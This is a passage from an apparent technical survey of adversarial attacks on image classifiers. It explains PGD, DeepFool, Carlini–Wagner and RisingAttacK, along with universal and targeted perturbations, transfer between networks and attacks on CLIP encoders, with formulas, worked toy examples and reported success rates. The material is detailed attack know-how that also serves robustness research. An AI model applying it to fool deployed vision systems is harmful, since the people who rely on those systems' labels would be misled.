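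PGD also starts from a random point, which is x plus noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε for each pixel. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists two differences from the basic iterative method, an earlier multi-step attack: the random start, and projection in place of clipping. Clipping and projection are the same operation for an L-infinity limit, so only the random start separates the two attacks in that case. The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times on one image and keep the best result.

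According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Aleksander Madry's group, which proposed PGD, ran it from many random points near real pictures and found that the runs ended at similar local maxima of the loss. They used between 7 and 100 steps, and argued that no attack relying only on gradients can do better. The similar endpoints are good evidence that PGD rarely misses a much more damaging perturbation nearby, but they cannot prove it, since all the runs follow the same kind of gradient and could miss the same places. PGD has nonetheless become the usual test for defences and the usual source of pictures for adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (December 2025) called it arguably the most widely used and powerful attack of its type.

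### Steps to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, returned to the smallest-change form and used the distance formula itself as the step. For two classes, the rule is

δ ← δ − g(x + δ)·∇g(x + δ) / ‖∇g(x + δ)‖₂².

Each step approximates the classifier as linear around the current image and moves the image to the boundary predicted by that approximation. This is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, applied to many variables. The process stops when the label changes. Because the steps often end on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation δ by 1.02 to push the image across.

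On the linear toy classifier, one step gives the exact answer, a perturbation of −(0.7/5.25) × (2, −1, 0.5), or about (−0.267, 0.133, −0.067), with a length of 0.306. On h, the same step raises x₂ to 0.433, which barely switches on the extra ReLU and leaves h at 0.04. A second step, with the new gradient (2, 2, 0.5), reaches the boundary at a total length of 0.311. The shortest perturbation for h still has a length of about 0.306, because it raises x₂ to exactly 0.42. DeepFool doesn't revise earlier steps, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claim only a good approximation of the minimum.

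With more than two classes, DeepFool uses the gaps between logits to estimate the distance to every other class at each step, and moves towards the nearest one. For an L-infinity limit, the step follows the gradient's sign. In the toy example, this gives the perturbation (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), the same as the fast gradient sign method with the smallest ε that works.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's L2 length as a fraction of the image's L2 length. On GoogLeNet, the average was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for the fast gradient sign method, about 25 times as much. This comparison favours DeepFool, because the sign method optimises a different norm and had to use one ε for the whole test set, large enough to mislabel 90 per cent of it. L-BFGS provides a fairer comparison. On a small MNIST network, its perturbations averaged 0.25 and took more than 4 seconds per image,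 while DeepFool's averaged 0.20 and took 0.11 seconds. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two methods produced perturbations of almost equal length, but L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds per image and DeepFool took 1.1. Because DeepFool was fast and its perturbations were small, it later became the building block of the first algorithm for universal perturbations.

### Aiming at a chosen class

In the two-class example, any wrong label is B. To see what a target changes, add a third class C, with

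z_A − z_C = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 0.4,

which is 0.8 at the original picture. The boundary between A and C is 0.8/√3, or about 0.462, away in L2 norm. An untargeted attacker would ignore it and take the shorter route to B. An attacker who needs C has to go the longer way and also make sure that B doesn't overtake C. At the nearest point of the C boundary, B still trails A by 0.3, so C wins as soon as the picture crosses. With an L-infinity limit the attacker needs at least 0.8/3 = 0.267 per pixel. The limit of 0.25 that was enough to reach B leaves C 0.05 short.

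For the sign methods, aiming at t again means replacing y by t and going downhill:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) interprets this as one step of gradient descent on the target's loss within the allowed range. Targeted PGD repeats it with a smaller step size and a projection. DeepFool has no targeted version because it chooses a class at every step. Making it always step towards the target t wouldn't be enough, since a third class might have the largest logit at the boundary between y and t.

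Aiming for a particular class reduces the success rate of single-step methods the most. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the fast gradient sign method at random classes, it succeeded on 42 per cent of MNIST digits and 2 per cent of ImageNet photographs, even though they tried many values of ε for each picture. Their multi-step version succeeded on 100 and 99 per cent. With 1,000 classes, the direction that raises the target class's score at the original picture seldom keeps that score above the other 999 over a long step.

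### Logit differences and saturated probabilities

The attacks so far follow the gradient of cross-entropy, a loss designed for training, and that gradient can round to zero. Suppose we multiply all the weights and the bias of the toy classifier by 100. The boundary doesn't move, so the picture is exactly as vulnerable as before, but g is now 70 and the probability of B is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The probability of A rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, so the gradient of the loss for A rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method returns the original picture. The softmax is then called saturated. A targeted loss, −log p_t, has a usable gradient here in theory, but a program that first computes p_t and then takes its logarithm can lose that gradient to rounding too.

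The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem. Its gradient in the rescaled example is (200, −100, 50), which points the same way as before. Carlini and Wagner built their attack on such differences. For a target t, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

With κ = 0, f is positive while some other class leads the target and zero once the target leads. While f is zero, the search only shortens δ. A positive κ makes the search keep raising the target until it leads by κ, which produces a longer perturbation and a more confident wrong label.

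For the toy picture, with B as the target and κ = 0, f equals g until g reaches zero. If c is below about 0.27, the best δ stops short of the boundary. Every larger c gives the same perturbation, of length 0.306. Under cross-entropy, only one value of c gave that perturbation, because that loss keeps falling with further movement after the label has changed. The choice of c matters more on real networks. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with needlessly long perturbations, because the first steps move quickly towards the target without keeping the perturbation short.

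They keep pixels valid through a change of variables. Instead of δ, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted list of numbers v, from which

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. A binary search chooses c. At the settings they used to compare losses, the search tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image. Most runs came close to their final result within 1,000 steps. They then round the pixels to integer levels from 0 to 255. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, a problem earlier papers had mostly ignored.

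To find the best function f, Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on MNIST. With random targets and the tanh variable, cross-entropy and the logit difference both always succeeded, producing perturbations with average L2 lengths of 4.35 and 3.47 respectively. The difference between probabilities succeeded only 44 per cent of the time, which they trace to the shape of the softmax. Along the line from a picture to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability stays near zero and then climbs steeply. They measured a gradient of about one millionth near the original picture and one half near the adversarial one, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

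Saturation also explains why defensive distillation looked more effective than it was. Training a network this way makes its logits roughly 100 times as large, and earlier tests had measured an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent. The logit-difference attack succeeded on every picture. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax also makes L-BFGS work, but it doesn't fix the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

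They also adapted the attack to other measures of the perturbation's size. An L-infinity penalty affects only the largest entry of δ, so reducing that entry can make another the largest, and the search oscillates. Their version penalises every entry above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all entries are below it. To change as few pixels as possible, they run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. For the toy picture, changing one pixel is enough, since lowering x₁ by 0.35 reaches the boundary.

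The table gives results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network Inception v3 labelled correctly. Each entry shows the average size of the successful perturbations and the success rate. The results for the hardest target are estimates from 100 sampled classes.

| Attack | Norm | Any wrong label | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | L2 | 0.32 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) | 2.22 (100%) |
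| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 (100%) | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| Repeated sign steps | L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | (0%) |

The attack never fails, even for the hardest target, which needs an L2 change about seven times as long as an untargeted attack does. Carlini and Wagner write that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value can produce any desired label. The untargeted average of 0.004, about one level out of 255, fits this claim better than the averages for random and hardest targets, about 1.5 and 2.5 levels. The attack does modestly better than repeated sign steps, which ran about ten times as fast.

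### Transfer to other networks

All these methods need the network's weights, yet the result often fools networks whose weights the attacker has never seen. Suppose a second toy network, trained for the same task, has learned

g₂(x) = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + x₃ − 0.3,

which also gives the picture a score of 0.7. Its weights differ from those of g but point in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. The sign step of 0.25 computed on g lowers g₂ to −0.05 and fools the second network too. The shortest perturbation for g, with a length of 0.306, lowers g₂ only to 0.17. Making it half as long again brings g₂ to −0.1.

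Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a perturbation only has to point broadly along a second network's gradient, and be long enough, to transfer to it. They suggest that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so their gradients broadly agree. Non-robust features would also help perturbations transfer, since two networks that rely on the same faint patterns can be fooled by the same changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ensemble of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start. The ensemble mislabelled 91.1 per cent of digits when they attacked all twelve networks together, and still mislabelled 87.9 per cent when they attacked just one.

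Much of the variation in early transfer results is due to the length of the perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues computed the smallest perturbations they could for one MNIST network, and these fooled a network of a different design, trained on the same digits, in 26.2 per cent of cases. When they lengthened the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 98 per cent. Carlini and Wagner controlled the margin directly through κ. Between two networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, the share of attacks that transferred rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100 per cent at κ = 20. An attack that stops at the first network's boundary is a poor test of transfer, because the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place.

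Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack transfers if the second network scores any wrong class above the right one, but a targeted attack transfers only if both networks score the target class highest, and the boundaries around that class may differ between them. Figures from Goodfellow and colleagues can be used to separate the two kinds of transfer. Of the adversarial digits that fooled their deep network, a classifier without hidden layers gave the same wrong label to 54.6 per cent. When both were wrong, they gave the same label in 84.6 per cent of cases, so about 65 per cent of the digits must have fooled the second classifier in some way. For the much less linear radial basis function network, about 29 per cent of the digits fooled it and 16.0 per cent received the same wrong label.

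These attacks had no target, so the shared label was one that both networks easily confused with the right one. An attacker who picks a target class at random doesn't have this advantage. The second network could also predict any of 998 wrong classes other than the target on ImageNet, compared with only eight on MNIST, so high transfer rates on digits are weak evidence about large classifiers.

### Success rates on undefended networks today

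An attacker who has the weights of an undefended classifier rarely fails to fool it, even with a chosen target class. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) introduced RisingAttacK in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. It is designed for the harder task of controlling the classifier's K highest-ranked classes and their order. For example, an attacker might want the classifier to rank car first, tree second and table third for a photograph of a dog. When K = 1, the task is an ordinary targeted attack.

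RisingAttacK extends the idea behind DeepFool to several conditions at once. At each step it treats the logits as linear functions of the pixels around the current picture, which turns the requirement that the target's logit exceed the others into a set of linear inequalities. It then looks for the shortest change that satisfies them all. Only changes along certain directions affect the inequalities, so the method finds these directions with a standard matrix decomposition and avoids a slow search through 150,528 pixel values. With one target there are six directions. The shortest change is a weighted sum of the directions. The method trims the most extreme 0.5 per cent of the change's entries, updates the picture and repeats. It alternates between measuring length from the current picture, which reaches the target quickly, and from the original, which then shortens the perturbation.

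Paniagua and colleagues tested RisingAttacK on four ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and DEiT-B, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. They used 1,000 photographs, one per class, that all four networks label correctly, and drew five random targets for each. The table compares RisingAttacK with its predecessor, QuadAttacK (2023), for a single target and 60 steps. The perturbation lengths are averages over successful attacks. The L1 and L2 headings in the paper appear to be swapped, since a perturbation's L1 norm can never be smaller than its L2 norm; the table here corrects for this.

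| Network | QuadAttacK success | QuadAttacK L2 | RisingAttacK success | RisingAttacK L2 | RisingAttacK L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.96% | 1.44 | 99.92% | 0.61 | 0.0064 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 1.52 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.0085 |
| ViT-B | 99.98% | 1.57 | 93.88% | 0.44 | 0.0060 |
| DEiT-B | 100% | 1.39 | 97.94% | 0.33 | 0.0052 |

The largest change to any pixel value averages between 1.3 and 2.2 levels out of 255, far below the usual limit of 8. Halving the number of steps barely changes the success rates, which are then 93.6 to 100 per cent of pictures for RisingAttacK and 97.7 to 99.9 per cent for QuadAttacK. Neither method works within a fixed size limit, so these rates count perturbations of any size that reach the target, and the size is reported separately.

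Paniagua and colleagues conclude that RisingAttacK consistently beats QuadAttacK, but their overall measure multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes, so much smaller perturbations can outweigh a lower success rate. For a single target at 60 steps, QuadAttacK succeeds at least as often on all four networks, while RisingAttacK makes smaller changes in L2 norm. With five ordered targets on ViT-B, RisingAttacK succeeds 57 per cent of the time and QuadAttacK 99.8 per cent. RisingAttacK has a clear advantage on long lists of targets, where it can dictate the top 25 classes of DenseNet-121 in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for QuadAttacK.

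The weights of these networks are public and fixed, so attacks that worked on them in 2025 still work in 2026. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are also two of the three designs that *DeepBaR*, by Martínez-Mejía and colleagues, attacks with hardware faults. An attacker who has the weights of either network can already make it assign almost any chosen label to a correctly labelled photograph without causing a fault.

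## One perturbation that fools a classifier on most images

The attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single δ for each of six ImageNet networks and added it to the 50,000 validation photographs, which they had not used to compute it. The predicted label changed for more than three-quarters of the photographs on every network. Once an attacker has such a δ, they can fool a new picture by adding it, without computing a gradient or accessing the network again.

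### Two conditions

A perturbation δ is universal for a classifier C if it satisfies

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and P( C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − τ,

where x is a random natural image, p selects the norm and τ is the share of images that may keep their label. With τ = 0.2, the same δ has to change the label of at least 80 per cent of images. The share of a test set whose label actually changes is the fooling ratio.

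The fooling ratio measures how often δ changes the network's label, whether or not either label is correct. If VGG-19 mislabels a clean photograph and δ corrects the label, the photograph still counts as fooled. A switch between two similar breeds of dog counts as much as a switch from a goose to a bus.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ε to 10 levels out of 255 in L-infinity norm, or to 2,000 in L2 norm on the same scale. Both limits are about 4 per cent of the corresponding norm of an average photograph. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations for single pictures averaged 0.19 per cent of the picture's L2 norm, so a single δ that works for most pictures is roughly twenty times as long.

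### The algorithm

The attacker collects a set X of pictures and starts with δ = 0. For each picture xᵢ in turn:

1. If C(xᵢ + δ) already differs from C(xᵢ), go on to the next picture.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from xᵢ + δ to find a short extra step r that changes the label.
3. Add the step and project: δ ← Π(δ + r).

With an L-infinity limit, the projection Π clips the entries of δ as in PGD. With an L2 limit, Π shortens δ to length ε if δ is longer than that. After each pass through X, the attacker measures the fooling ratio on X and stops once it reaches 1 − τ.

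A step that fools one picture, or the projection, can give an earlier picture its old label back. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the loop is not guaranteed to converge. It is designed to find a universal perturbation within the limit, not the shortest one. Shuffling X produces a different result each time. Five perturbations for GoogLeNet looked alike but were nearly at right angles to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

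### Fooling ratios and transfer

The main experiments used 10,000 training images, about ten per class. The table gives fooling ratios on the validation images. For the last column, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the L-infinity perturbation computed on the named network and tested it on the other five.

| Network | L2 limit | L-infinity limit | On the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
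| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The ratios on X differ from these by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the perturbations work about as well on other pictures as on those used to compute them. A δ computed from only 500 pictures, one for every two classes, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30 per cent of the validation pictures.

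Transfer is highest between closely related networks, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and CaffeNet with VGG-F. Between the other networks it ranges from 39 to 64 per cent. Random noise with an L2 norm of 2,000 changes about 10 per cent of CaffeNet's labels, but this is only a rough baseline, because a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 10 levels has an L2 norm of almost 3,900 on a VGG-sized picture. Length probably accounts for part of the transfer, as it does for single-picture attacks, since universal perturbations are far longer than is needed to fool a classifier on most pictures.

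### Why a few labels absorb most pictures

The new labels are very unevenly distributed. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class i to class j whenever most images of class i received label j after the perturbation. The graph fell into separate clusters, and the arrows in each cluster mostly led to a single label, which they call a dominant label. The algorithm is not designed to produce dominant labels, and they suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

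A linear classifier shows why a fixed δ would favour this outcome anyway. The toy classifier from before, g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.2, outputs A when g is positive and B when it is negative. Adding δ changes g by w·δ, which is the same for every picture. The perturbation (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) lowers every score by 0.875. A picture with a score of 0.7 drops to −0.175 and changes from A to B, but a picture with a score of −0.5 drops to −1.375 and is classified even more firmly as B. If the two classes are equally common, one δ can fool at most half the pictures, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. Fooling all of them would require adding δ to some pictures and subtracting it from others.

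The 2016 algorithm never converges on these two pictures if ε is large enough not to limit its steps. The first step lowers all scores by 0.7, which takes the first picture to the boundary and the second to −1.2. The second picture then needs a step of +1.2, which makes the net change +0.5 and puts the first picture at 1.2, with its old label. The next pass repeats the cycle, so only one of the two pictures is fooled at any time.

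With more classes the limit almost disappears. In a linear network the logits become

z(x + δ) = z(x) + Wδ,

so every picture receives the same additions. Suppose one picture has logits (3, 1, 0), another has (0, 2, 1), and Wδ is (−1, 0, 3). The sums are (2, 1, 3) and (−1, 2, 4), and both pictures end up in the third class. Only pictures that already had that label keep it. With 1,000 equally common classes, a δ that sends everything to one class has a fooling ratio of 99.9 per cent. In a deep network the additions vary from picture to picture, which leaves room for several dominant labels instead of one.

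### Boundaries that face the same way

The linear argument works because the boundary has the same orientation everywhere. To see how far this holds in a deep network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many validation images and computed r(x), the shortest perturbation that moves each image x across the boundary. Each r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where the image crosses it. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix N.

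The singular values of N measure how strongly its columns, the normals, concentrate along each of a series of perpendicular directions. A two-class linear classifier has only one nonzero singular value because all its normals are parallel. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, while those of randomly chosen vectors fall slowly, so most of CaffeNet's normals must lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values.

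If that subspace matters, even a random vector inside it should fool the classifier on many pictures. The team drew a random vector of L2 norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to pictures that had not contributed to N. It changed nearly 38 per cent of the labels, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector from the whole space and 85 per cent for the algorithm's perturbation. The shared orientation is therefore real and useful to an attacker, but much of the effect depends on choosing the right direction within the subspace.

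The smaller space helps because a random vector of length ℓ in m dimensions typically has a component of only ℓ/√m along any given direction. To reach a flat boundary at distance 1, it needs a length of about √m, which is 10 for a subspace of 100 dimensions and 388 for all 150,528 pixel values of a VGG-sized picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this into a theorem in their 2017 analysis. Suppose all boundaries are flat and at distance 1, and their normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector no longer than √(e·m)/τ, with e ≈ 2.718, such that either adding or subtracting it changes the label for a share 1 − τ of pictures. With m = 100 and τ = 0.2, the guaranteed length is about 82, compared with the estimate of 10 above, so the bound is loose.

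They also concluded that flat boundaries cannot fully explain universal perturbations. In deep networks the normals usually span more dimensions than there are classes, and the theorem then permits perturbations much longer than those the algorithm finds. The theorem also lets the attacker choose the perturbation's sign for each picture, but a universal perturbation must be the same for every picture.

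### Shared directions of curvature

A curved boundary removes the problem with the sign. Suppose the region with label A is a disc of radius 5 and a picture lies 4 from its centre, so the nearest point of the boundary is 1 away. A sideways move, at right angles to the line from the centre to the picture, would never cross a flat boundary at that nearest point. It does leave the disc, after a distance of 3 in either direction, because 4² + 3² = 5². If the boundaries near most pictures curve inwards along the same direction, one vector along that direction can take most of them across.

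To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10. They averaged the boundary's curvature over 100 training pictures and kept the most strongly curved directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85 per cent of the validation pictures, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training pictures. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. The evidence for ImageNet is less direct. Cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary curve strongly along the perturbation that the 2016 algorithm found and hardly at all along random directions.

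The curved directions also overlap between networks, including CaffeNet and VGG-16, which would help explain why perturbations transfer. But a curved boundary does not in general make a classifier easier to fool. In the disc, for example, the shortest distance to the boundary is still 1. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that how easily a classifier can be fooled on a picture depends on the picture's distance from the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. It treats the link between curved directions and attack directions in neural networks as a correlation.

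*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) extended the analysis by measuring the curvature of each class's boundary against all the other classes. According to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* by Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), it found that accuracy and vulnerability are intertwined, which suggests that any gain in robustness reduces accuracy. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which part of a network's accuracy comes from patterns that small perturbations can change.

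### Training the perturbation directly

The DeepFool loop handles one picture at a time and is slow. Shafahi and colleagues treated δ as something to train, much like a network's weights, and solved

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ min{ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), β } subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Each step averages the gradient over a small batch of pictures, moves δ in the direction that increases the loss, and projects it back within the limit. The cap β is necessary because cross-entropy is unbounded above. Without the cap, one picture with a loss of 400 would count as much as 80 fooled pictures with a loss of 5 each, and the optimiser could raise the average by making the classifier very wrong on a single picture.

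The attack on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 training pictures and an L-infinity limit of 8 levels against a wide residual network with 95.2 per cent accuracy. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6 per cent, and the three other update rules tested reduced it to between 13.1 and 13.8 per cent. A network that gave every CIFAR-10 picture the same label would score 10 per cent, so the lower figures are about what we would expect if most of the perturbed pictures received one label. On ImageNet, the method reduced the accuracy of several networks to below 20 per cent and ran 13 times as fast as the 2016 algorithm.

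Another approach trains a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbation. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) and *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) describe early versions. Poursaeed and colleagues feed the generator a fixed pattern of random noise, rescale its output to the allowed norm and add the result to training pictures. They then run the classifier on these pictures and use the gradient of the loss to adjust the generator, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. Because the noise pattern never changes, the trained generator yields a single δ. Under the L2 limit, this method had a higher fooling ratio than the 2016 algorithm on VGG-19 (94.9 per cent against 84.5) but a lower one on ResNet-152 (79.5 against 88.5).

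The next table shows fooling ratios that the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues collected, all for white-box attacks using ImageNet pictures.

| Method | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool loop (2016) | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Generator (2017) | 82.7% | 83.7% | 80.1% | – |
| Generator rewarded for varied output (2018) | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
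| Gradient steps on a logit gap (2020) | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Gradient steps on logit similarity (2021) | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |

The last two methods adjust δ directly, without a generator. The survey's preference for them seems right, since training a generator has brought no consistent gain. Other methods need no photographs because they disturb the hidden layers instead of the label.

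### Sending most pictures to a chosen class

A targeted universal perturbation δ must make the classifier C assign the target label t to most pictures x, so that C(x + δ) = t. A backdoor trigger has the same effect in a network that the attacker has altered. In early work on ImageNet, Poursaeed and colleagues produced targeted universal perturbations using the cross-entropy of the target class as the loss, and noticed patterns in δ that resembled the target. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) quotes their targeted fooling ratio, the share of pictures that receive the target label, as 52 per cent on the network Inception v3.

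Zhang and colleagues proposed that such a perturbation is best thought of as the picture and the photograph as the noise. They fed VGG-19 the photograph alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and correlated the resulting lists of 1,000 logits. They first checked this measure by adding together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and 96 per cent of the time that was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's.

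Zhang and colleagues then added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" to a photograph. The logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. With a PGD perturbation made for a single picture, the sum's logits instead stayed close to the photograph's, even though the label had changed. They conclude that universal perturbations contain dominant features of their own, whereas single-image perturbations work only in combination with their picture.

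This result follows partly from the optimisation, which searches for a δ that produces the same label on thousands of different photographs. Any δ that succeeds must outweigh the photographs, which in the linear network means only that Wδ is larger than the differences between a picture's own logits. Changing the photographs the attacker uses is a better test of the idea. Zhang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections made for object detection, and with Places365, a collection of scenes, and the attack worked almost as well. With VOC, targeted fooling ratios averaged over eight target classes ranged from 47 per cent on AlexNet to 75 per cent on VGG-16. Plain white pictures and Gaussian noise worked less well. The background images evidently have to share some structure with natural photographs, so calling them "noise" is too strong.

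Targeted universal perturbations seldom produce the target class on another network. The sea lion perturbation made on VGG-19 caused VGG-16 to classify 44.5 per cent of pictures as sea lions. On ResNet-152 the figure was only 0.01 per cent, though the perturbation still changed 35 per cent of the labels. Outside the two VGG networks, the target class transferred for at most 1.7 per cent of pictures. A dominant feature in this sense is specific to one network or a family of similar ones, unlike the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which many networks learn.

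A perturbation that makes a classifier label nearly every image "sea lion" is also easy to notice. Class-discriminative perturbations are meant to change the labels of only chosen source classes, which the 2021 survey argues makes them stealthier. In the double-targeted version, the attacker picks one source class and one target class and minimises the sum of two losses. Minimising the first lowers the source class's logit and raises the target's on images of the source class. The second is cross-entropy on all other images, which penalises any change to their correct labels.

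Sending one class to a chosen label without affecting similar classes is hard in a linear network. An attacker could lower only the source class's logit, which would hardly affect other pictures, but each source picture would then be assigned to the class with its second-highest logit. Raising the target's logit as well would also misclassify pictures of other classes that were already close to the target. The attack therefore depends largely on δ having different effects on different pictures, which only a non-linear network allows.

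### A comparison under equal conditions

Most of these methods differ in both the loss and the training procedure, so their published figures don't show which change helped. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), Weng, Luo and colleagues compared six untargeted losses using the same training procedure. Each run made five passes through 20,000 pictures, with an L-infinity limit of 10 levels. They also tested generators that produce a different perturbation for every picture. Those perturbations are not universal in the sense used here, so the following figures come only from the runs with a single fixed δ.

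The first two columns show the average fooling ratio across VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 when the attacker has the weights. The last column shows the average when perturbations are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, using ImageNet training images.

| What the loss does | ImageNet pictures | COCO pictures | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the logits dissimilar to the clean ones (cosine) | 96.1% | 95.6% | 71.3% |
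| Raises cross-entropy for the original label | 94.2% | 93.3% | 59.9% |
| Does the same using the change in the logits | 94.2% | 94.0% | 61.5% |
| Raises activity in the hidden layers | 90.0% | 90.0% | 35.1% |
| Closes the gap between the top two logits | 88.3% | 77.5% | 57.0% |
| Aims at the least likely class | 87.9% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

The cosine loss performs best in every column, and its lead is largest for transfer. It is also one of the simplest, since it needs no correct labels. Weng and colleagues report no significant difference between the two sets of training pictures. This is true for most of the losses, but the logit gap does almost 11 percentage points worse with COCO.

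They also found that even 100 training pictures gave high fooling ratios on ResNet-50, both with and without a target. The 2016 method therefore needed thousands of pictures mostly because of a weakness in its DeepFool loop. They compared perturbations aimed at "goose" by the logits these produced. The correlations were about 0.9 for two different losses on the same network but much lower between networks, so the network affects the perturbation far more than the pictures or the loss do.

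For targeted attacks, the logit gap was the best of three losses. With this loss, adding one fixed pattern to arbitrary photographs made ResNet-50 output the chosen class for 77.0 per cent of them and VGG-19 for 79.4 per cent, averaged over eight target classes. Both networks are also *DeepBaR* targets, but this attack requires no fault.

The choice of source network matters more for targeted transfer than for untargeted transfer. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 with the logit-gap loss caused DenseNet-121 to predict the target class for 18.4 per cent of images and ResNet-18 for 14.4 per cent, but GoogLeNet for only 2.6 per cent. Those made on VGG-19 did so for at most 1.2 per cent of images on any of the same three networks.

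### Universal perturbations for shared image encoders

Recent work has moved from classifiers with a fixed list of classes to CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training). CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned pictures, so that a picture and a matching caption produce similar lists of numbers. It can label a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a goose". Developers also reuse its image encoder in many other systems, so a δ that disrupts the encoder could affect all of them.

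AdvCLIP (2023) was the first universal attack on CLIP, according to *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025). Its perturbations transferred to new data and new tasks, but the attacker still needed partial knowledge of the target model. *X-Transfer Attacks* introduces perturbations meant to work without that knowledge and to transfer simultaneously across data, domains, models and tasks, which it calls super transferability. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to craft attacks that must also produce a chosen output. Between ImageNet classifiers, attacks that must both transfer and produce a chosen output fail most often. A perturbation may still change a third of the labels on a new network but almost never produce the intended one.

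## Confident labels for unnatural images, and perturbations aimed at hidden layers

All the attacks described so far start from a photograph, limit the size of the change and aim at the label. An attacker can instead drop the limit and search all possible pictures, finding images that look like static or abstract patterns but that a network labels with near certainty. An attacker can also keep the limit and aim at the outputs of a hidden layer. The fault attacks use both ideas. Some fooling images in *FooBaR* start from computer icons, and the loss in *DeepBaR* drives a hidden layer's outputs to zero.

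### Evolving a picture for every class

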